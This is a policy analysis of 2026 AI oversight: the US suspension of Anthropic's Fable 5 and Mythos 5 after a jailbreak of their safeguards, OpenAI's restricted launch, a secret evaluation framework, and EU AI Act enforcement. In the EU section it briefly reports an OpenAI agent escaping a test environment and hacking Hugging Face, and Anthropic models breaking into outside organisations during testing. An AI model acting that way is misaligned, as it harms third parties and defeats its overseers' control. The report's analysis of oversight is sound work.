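Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Formally, this was a voluntary, access-only regime. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that it could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the reviews were too short. A later clause preserved every power that agencies already had by law, so Trump kept export controls even though he had declined to create a new veto.

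### Eighteen days without the models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it, for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

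Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower way past some of the safeguards, and the government learned of it. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in Newstimes, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

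On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing specified American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as writing that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had made concessions by then. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming work more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with its own engineers working alongside them. It also promised to warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government research. According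 to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Lutnick said the company had also agreed to coordinate with the government on future models.

If Anthropic keeps these promises, testers will have less reason to worry about hollow access. Some of the promises extended work the company was already doing, so it is hard to say how much the sanction added. The two sides also negotiated in private, so other companies could not see exactly what had satisfied the government.

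### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

Export controls restrict what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes its rules, but it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China.

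The rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, the law can treat this as an export to China. Commerce applied this rule to everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the only way to obey the order immediately was to shut everyone out. With several weeks' notice, it might have kept the models running for customers whose staff it could verify.

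A person who types a question into an AI model and reads the reply has probably not received an export. The model's weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, and they stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

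Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its replies to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules on deemed exports exempt ordinary computer programs, even though an expert can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers another argument, that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop or use a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers.

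The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave officials some grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide ban on that basis.

Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the customer with much less to gain from the case.

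### What officials and Anthropic say happened

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and the company refused. Sacks said the technique could make a cyberweapon work, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Another official, whom Politico quoted anonymously, said the government had turned to export controls only after "begging" the company for hours to cooperate.

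Anthropic did not say in its public statements of 12 and 30 June whether it had refused such a request. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that the demonstration had revealed a few minor software weaknesses. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them reproduced the most serious part of the demonstration. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable had done nothing unusual.

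The two accounts are compatible on most points. Officials probably asked Anthropic to act, and Anthropic probably thought the flaw too small to justify withdrawing a major product three days after launch. The two sides disagreed mainly about how dangerous the flaw was. The public evidence on that question favours Anthropic, although much of it comes from the company. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

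Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He said this work belonged to CAISI. But the government has not published an assessment explaining why officials considered the flaw so serious.

### Whether the order was justified

A government could reasonably have wanted Fable 5 offline for a few days. Only its safeguards kept the public from Mythos, which by Anthropic's own account was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials could not be sure on 12 June that a narrow jailbreak would stay narrow. They had reason to distrust Anthropic's reassurances, because the company would lose a great deal of money by withdrawing the model. They could also reverse a shutdown, but not a successful attack on a hospital or power grid.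 Even the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is mostly hostile, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

This argument does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The jailbreak got past Fable's safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. Officials may have worried about those partners' foreign staff, but Lutnick did not explain this. The argument also does not explain why the public went without Fable for more than two weeks, when officials could have checked Anthropic's claims about rival models in a few days.

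Critics also suspected that the government had singled out a company it disliked. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities. Hegseth, whose department was still fighting Anthropic in court, publicly welcomed the order. Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter because the law did not require them to. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed poor preparation. According to PYMNTS, he told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks, hired too few experts, and ended up with an "almost vibes-based system".

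The available evidence supports a short suspension of Fable 5 while experts checked the flaw, but not an unexplained worldwide order covering both models. Undisclosed government evidence could change that judgement, but officials could have shown any such evidence to Anthropic, which says that on 12 June it had received no specific details of their concern.

### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the government shut down Anthropic's models. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to give the model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

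OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, describe a simple procedure in which OpenAI sent customers' names to the government and officials responded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", but that agreeing to it was the best way to reach the public within weeks.

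CAISI then tested the model further, with OpenAI's engineers in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the model went on general sale two days later. A White House official objected to the phrase in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*

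This is some of the best evidence that a threat changed an AI company's behaviour. OpenAI had announced what it would have preferred to do, but it did something else two weeks after its main rival lost two products. It also had other reasons for caution, since GPT-5.6 was its most capable model yet at cyber tasks and OpenAI gave uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for releasing it in phases. Fear of the government probably explains the approved list of customers better than it explains the decision to start with a small group.

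### The secret framework

At the end of July, the government completed the voluntary framework required by the June order, and on 4 August it went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a few other companies. It did not publish the text, as Forlini (2026) reported the same day in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

People who attended briefings described parts of it in another Axios *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models (those that developers do not release for download) that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a secure environment with a log of everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final product, which makes the tests more realistic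 but leaves less time to fix any problems the tests reveal.

Companies outside the meetings had to guess at the rules. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that these companies might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. A source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

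In August the campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued. Its page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), argues that officials now decide in secret which companies can release their products and who can use them. The group narrowed its request during the lawsuit, but on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

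According to Bot Mutiny's description of the list, it contains the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The first message dates from the day before GPT-5.6's limited launch, and the last from more than two months after that model went on general sale. The government therefore continued to approve early customers well after the arrangement that OpenAI had called a short-term step. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the framework's legal authority, the government pointed to the draft executive order of 24 May.

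### The argument about "de facto licensing"

Critics with very different politics describe these measures as a de facto licensing system. A post from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, argued that the June order had in practice created an involuntary approval system. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result was likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, who made the argument at greatest length, wrote that the export controls, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together created a licensing system, though no single step did.

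The administration replies that section 3(c) forbids mandatory licensing and that companies alone decide when to release their models. No company is known to have asked for permission under the framework and failed to get it. The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. A real licensing system for dangerous AI would probably cover them, because a developer cannot recall a downloaded model.

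Kessler undermined the administration's position at the July hearing. A congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. He was openly threatening to use export controls against companies that stay out of a voluntary scheme.

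Companies may also have joined for reasons other than fear. Just Security's essay on the order argues that large developers gain from such a scheme because they help write the rules and receive the government's endorsement, while smaller rivals struggle to become trusted partners. If so, leading companies might cooperate without any threat. But these benefits do not explain why Altman called GPT-5.6's limited release bad news.

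The critics are mostly right about the few companies with the strongest closed models. These companies behave as though they need permission, and the official responsible for export controls has told them what may happen if they do not cooperate. In one respect they are worse off than a company with a licence, because the government must normally show that a licence holder has broken a condition before taking the licence away. Anthropic went through government testing before launch and got no such protection.

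### What Anthropic was punished for

The government's complaint was that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw a model after someone else found a flaw in it. An access-only regime normally has no way to respond to such a refusal. For 18 days, export controls gave the United States something close to a veto over release, although the legal basis for it was uncertain.

How the withdrawal affects other companies' willingness to accept testing depends on whether they think testing makes a shutdown more or less likely. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that giving access costs a company $20m and a shutdown would cost it $300m. If there is a 10 per cent chance that outsiders will find a flaw after release that leads to a shutdown, the expected loss is $30m. If government testers found half of those flaws first and let the company fix them quietly, the expected loss would fall by $15m. The net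 cost of access would then be $5m, so a much weaker threat would be enough to persuade the company to give it.

But if officials use testers' findings to justify shutdowns, giving testers access may become riskier for a company than refusing it. If access adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a shutdown and testing prevents none, it costs the company an expected $35m. Kessler's testimony would encourage companies to fear that access could lead to a shutdown, because he linked the decision about Anthropic to assessments by CAISI, which belongs to the same department as BIS. According to the Atlantic Council article, companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to enforcement.

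Amazon reported the flaw in this case, so refusing to let CAISI test Fable would not have helped Anthropic. The right lesson for a company is to seek more testing before release, especially by the partners and rivals most likely to find its mistakes afterwards.

### The missing middle of the pyramid

After a few hours of persuasion, officials went almost to the top of the enforcement pyramid. They could have sent Anthropic a written finding with a deadline of a few days, published a warning, or asked it to switch off cyber tasks while it repaired the classifier. They could also have limited the order to Fable, or to users in the countries named in the rule they cited. The government had even removed one of the milder options. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a report that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its reviews of models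 while they implemented the executive order.

Braithwaite allows a regulator to skip persuasion when it has a compelling reason, and officials believed they had one. But even if Commerce had wanted a milder sanction, it had few ready. BIS had no procedure for ordering a company to repair an AI model, so it used a power designed for chip shipments. Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected a regulator in that position to hold back, but BIS acted over a flaw that may have been minor.

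The government lifted the controls more gradually. It restored access to Mythos for selected organisations after two weeks, and to both models four days later, as Anthropic made changes and promises. This was much closer to tit-for-tat than the Pentagon's treatment of the company, because Anthropic could end the penalty by cooperating.

### Learning from a secret standard

A sanction can improve other companies' behavior only if they know what caused it. Lutnick's letter did not give the government's reasons, and the framework that followed does not clearly define which models it covers. Developers could not tell from the episode how serious a jailbreak must be before officials demand a withdrawal, or how quickly a company would have to respond.

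Companies could learn that refusing a request from the White House is dangerous. That may produce quick cooperation, but it makes them attentive to officials' moods as well as to real risks. A company might delay a harmless model to please the government, or assume that a dangerous one was safe because no official had objected. OpenAI's restricted launch also kept GPT-5.6 from many of the people who defend computer systems, an objection the company itself raised.

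Companies in regular contact with officials can learn more. After the talks over GPT-5.6, Altman expected the next release to go more smoothly because OpenAI now understood the process. Smaller developers have not had that experience, and they may need it more than the larger companies do when they catch up.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published cyber test could show attackers what to try, and companies could train their models to pass it without making them safer. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. Officials could similarly publish how severe a jailbreak must be before they intervene, without describing any particular jailbreak.

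### Whether the threat is still credible

Under tit-for-tat, a regulator forgives a company once it cooperates, so lifting a sanction after 18 days does not make it a bluff. The government had also shown that it would accept serious harm, since the shutdown hurt American customers and left allies without a tool that some of them used for cyber defence.

Refusing a request from officials does cost a company less if the government forgives quickly. Suppose a shutdown costs the company $10m a day, refusing raises the chance of one by 15 percentage points, and complying would cost $20m. If the company expects a shutdown to last 18 days, refusing costs it $27m on average, so it complies. If it expects the government to relent after a week, refusing costs $10.5m on average, and it might as well refuse and make concessions later if it has to.

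The company also has to judge why the government relented. Lutnick credited Anthropic's cooperation, and if that was the reason, the government's threat remains credible. But Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, and officials may have wanted a way to end it. Anthropic also had a reason to settle quickly. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale.

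OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 restricted for nine days after the government lifted the controls on Anthropic, which suggests that OpenAI still took the threat of controls seriously. A ruling that remote use is not an export would weaken that threat far more than the early end of the controls did. But a company that wanted such a ruling might have to keep its best model off the market until a judge acted. In Anthropic's separate case against the Pentagon, a court took 17 days to suspend the government's measures, almost as long as Anthropic took to negotiate an end to the export controls.

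## The European Union: a ladder of powers written into law

A company needs no permission from the European Union to release an AI model. But the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lets officials demand documents about a model, examine it, ask the company to withdraw it, and fine a company that refuses. These steps are set out in advance, much like the enforcement pyramid, whereas American officials had to respond to Anthropic in June 2026 with a power designed for chip shipments. European officials gained the formal powers only on 2 August 2026, and by early December they had publicly used only the mildest one.

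### From conversation to recall

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, secure their models against attack and report serious incidents. These harms include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, as the Commission explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

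The office normally begins with "technical compliance dialogues". In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls these its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that a developer must keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

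Article 92 allows the office to conduct its own evaluation of the model if the company's answers were insufficient, or to investigate a risk to the whole EU, for example after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. Outside experts may carry out the evaluation, and the Commission may ask for source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the rules for these evaluations, addresses the risk that a company will grant access too limited for proper testing. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can specify how fast the model must respond, and the company may not impose technical limits that seriously obstruct the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the testers tried, so that the company can't learn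 their questions and prepare its next model for them.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company obey the Act, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This gives the company a way to end the dispute by cooperating, an option that Hegseth and Trump did not offer Anthropic.

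The Act's penalty for ignoring a request to withdraw a model is a fine, so a rich company could in theory pay and keep selling. But under the implementing regulation, the Commission can in urgent cases order a company to keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. This comes close to a veto, although the Commission would need evidence of both.

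A company could challenge such an order in court. The Commission created this power in its own implementing rules, and the parts of the Act it cites as authority mention only detailed arrangements, conditions and procedural safeguards.

### Rights of reply and the maximum fine

Article 94 gives AI developers the same procedural rights that an earlier EU law gives manufacturers, including reasons for a decision and normally a chance to respond before it is made. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can see the documents behind those findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the rest of the file. In the US, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with the export-control letter. The EU rights delay a penalty but also make it more likely to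 survive in court.

Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15m, whichever is higher. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for those refusals as for other breaches of the Act. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

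OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was roughly $13bn, so the largest fine it could receive in 2026 would be about $390m. Christoph estimates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face more than €9bn. The €15m maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500m.

In the earlier example, full access cost a company $50m, including the risk of a damaging finding. If the company faces the maximum fine of $390m for refusing, it will give access when refusal raises the chance of the fine by at least 13 percentage points. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate. If the company expects a tenth of the maximum, or $39m, it will refuse even if the fine is certain.

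Losing European customers could cost more. A company that earns a fifth of its $13bn annual revenue in the EU would lose about $430m in sales if it sold nothing there for two months.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes developers' duties in broad terms, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice on how to fulfil them. The Commission published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to send the AI Office a report on each advanced model's risks before putting the model on the market, and normally to have outside evaluators test it. They can choose those evaluators, so the Code does not guarantee government testers access.

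Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories, and that other companies should expect more numerous and more detailed requests for information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

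The code is a form of cooperation in the shadow of hierarchy, except that the law already exists. It also avoids much of the free-riding that weakens a threat to legislate, because the extra scrutiny falls only on companies that refuse to sign.

These incentives did not persuade Meta, which was also missing from the known American and British testing arrangements. Its refusal is only weak evidence against the theory, because the company still has to obey the Act. Meta may have decided that choosing its own methods was worth the extra paperwork.

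### A year of duties without penalties

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026). During that year, companies knew when enforcement would begin.

The Commission received information from developers and discussed their safety practices with them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that officials were "very cooperative". Companies were less forthcoming about their training data. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions of it, while the open-source company Hugging Face had published detailed ones. A precise list of sources could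 help copyright owners sue, so companies had a strong reason to delay publishing one.

European officials also had to wait for Anthropic's Mythos, seeking access for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Pisonero Hernández, a reporter for Agence Europe, writes that Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that access would become mandatory in August where necessary. Anthropic may have agreed because that date was near, or because it was ready by then to share the model more widely.

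### The first four months of enforcement

The new powers came just after two serious accidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said on 31 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said that not every developer had received one, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. If that was the real reason, officials were doing roughly what responsive regulation recommends, using a formal power only where dialogue had produced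 too little information.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for developers to get their house in order, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall their models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Ayres and Braithwaite would have preferred the Commission not to state such a threat openly.

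In October, news outlets reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests. These may have been the August requests or a second round. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Officials wanted to know how the companies secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored customers' use. The Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control.

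On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's accidents and could open them that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

| Step | Legal basis | Publicly known use by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Articles 91, 92 and 93 each allow talks first | Regular since August 2025 |
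| Request for documents and information | Article 91 | From 24 August 2026 |
| Evaluation of a model | Article 92 | None |
| Request to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Article 93 | None |
| Urgent order to keep a model off the market | Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | None |
| Fine | Article 101 | None, but two cases in preparation |

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the accidents. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exclusion covers the two companies' tests. The exclusion would give less protection to tests of models already on sale. But if courts read it broadly, the AI Office might also find it hard to demand a model before release, when testing is most useful.

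OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code and volunteered documents, yet they could be the first companies to face formal cases. Other developers might conclude that openness gets them into trouble, much as pilots did when the Federal Aviation Administration collected their reports itself. Silence is also risky under the Act, because companies must report serious incidents and the Commission can fine them for misleading answers. The Commission's penalties for the accidents will probably discourage openness less if it visibly credits prompt reporting.

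### Would the Commission go further?

The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The office can also call on a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*).

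A team of that size can probably read the answers of a few leading developers, but it would struggle to evaluate several models in depth at once. Hiring outside experts may also be difficult. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months, and many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

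Most of those companies are American, so enforcement can also start a trade dispute. Stan reports that President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google. Tariffs would hurt European carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI, and their governments might then urge the Commission to be lenient. The pressure did not stop the Commission from acting against technology companies under other laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexual images made with the Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fortune reported that the EU had imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in the last week of July.

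Frontier developers have little reason to expect a postponement of the rules that apply to them, though companies could also see the 2026 amendments to the Act as a sign of weakness. Legislators postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2028. But they kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

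A recall would be the hardest step to take. European businesses and public services rely on American models, and Europe has few alternatives of its own. When European customers lost Fable 5 in June, they could blame Washington, but the Commission would have to answer for a recall it ordered. Companies can also threaten to stay out of the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

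The Commission's milder steps are more credible because they leave the model on sale. It can request repairs, accept binding commitments or impose a moderate fine.

### Two views of powers held in reserve

The optimistic view is that companies cooperate because they know the Commission can take stronger measures, even if it rarely goes beyond asking questions. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened cases within months of the law taking effect for the largest platforms, and he says companies began to take it seriously even though none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He doesn't measure how much their behaviour changed, but his claim fits Grabosky and Braithwaite's description of agencies that have enormous powers and seldom use them.

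Sceptics expect companies to take a power less seriously if officials never use it. The managers at Peach Bottom changed too little when the US nuclear regulator had the authority to close their plant but had not used it. Christoph himself warns that if the AI Office accepts vague promises, developers will draw "the obvious conclusion" about its willingness to confront them. Slow cases also weaken the threat. The Commission opened its first Digital Services Act case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120m two years later. An AI company can release several generations of models in that time. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 campaigners were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

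The record so far supports the optimists on formal commitments and the sceptics on substance. Most leading developers signed the code before the Commission could fine anyone, but they said little about their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents after the accidents, but officials found the documents inadequate. The Commission then used its first formal power within three weeks of receiving it, so companies can no longer assume that it will rely on talks alone. They still have no evidence that it would keep a popular model off the market.

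### European access compared with American and British access

European officials have much stronger legal rights than their American and British counterparts, but they appear to have obtained less access. CAISI and UK AISI have tested models before release, while the AI Office has not announced an evaluation under Article 92. European officials were still asking for access to Mythos long after Anthropic had briefed the US government on it in April 2026.

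This may be partly because the AI Office has less to offer companies than testers who can draw on secret intelligence. The AI Office is also part of the institution that can fine a company or request a recall, so a damaging finding may do the company more harm. A developer might willingly show a British tester a flaw that it would show the AI Office only if the law required it.

Legal rights would matter more in a dispute with Washington like the one over British testing in September 2026. In the earlier example of that dispute, Britain needed to threaten an expected cost of just over $5m. If refusing the AI Office raised the chance of a $390m fine by only 1.5 percentage points, the expected cost would be nearly $6m, which would be enough. But if the Act's exclusion for testing covers unreleased models, the AI Office could not make that threat until the model was on sale.

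## Bills that would put the escalation steps into US law

The European Union has written its steps for dealing with AI developers into law, and several American proposals since 2025 would do something similar. Most of them would punish a developer for refusing a test. They differ much more on what the government could do if a developer allows the test and its model does badly. None had become law by early December 2026.

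### Five proposals

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted to license AI developers. Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is milder. The Energy Department would test models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and developers would have to supply code, training data and model weights on request. A company that did not take part could not release its model. The senators say they want to give Congress evidence for later rules, and the department would have to recommend a system of federal oversight within 360 days. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. Senator Blackburn's office has published a much larger bill with sections under the same headings.

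Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, following their June draft. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to support the June draft. The bill's testing rules cover developers that earned more than $5bn and spent at least $10bn on AI over the previous three years. Each would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request. The bill went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

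Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require developers to keep the technical means to suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a suspension or shutdown after a serious incident. It would not require developers to let anyone test their models.

The other two proposals have not yet been introduced in Congress. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a policy outline, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, under which government examiners would test models. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety campaigners attacked the draft and the company promised changes.

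The three bills expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In September, Semafor reported that the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before then was one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing.

### Refusing a test and failing one

The table separates penalties for refusing a test from penalties for failing one. Penalizing refusal gives a company a reason to let testers in, while penalizing failure gives it a reason to fix the model but also more reason to fear testing.

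| Proposal | Who gives access, and to whom | Penalty for refusing | What may follow a bad finding | Who decides, and how fast | What a court reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, to the Energy Department | No lawful release, and at least $1m a day | A report and recommendations | Congress, with no deadline | Nothing, as the department cannot block a tested model |
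| FRONTIER Act | The largest developers, to licensed private verifiers | Up to $1m a day, and a court order to comply | An order restricting the model, if a catastrophe is imminent | The commerce secretary, immediately if necessary | The final order, for legality and reasonableness |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | None | Nothing, until an incident happens outside testing | The homeland security secretary, once an incident has happened | The order, if the company petitions within 60 days |
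| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers, to evaluators they choose | Hashim mentions none | A court order blocking the model | A federal court, after Commerce petitions it | The whole case, without deference to Commerce |
| ARI's outline | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations that spend $100m a year on training, to government examiners | Penalties of unstated size | A halt under the company's own safety framework, or an emergency order | Senior officials immediately, with 72 hours to go to court | Whether substantial evidence shows present or imminent severe harm |

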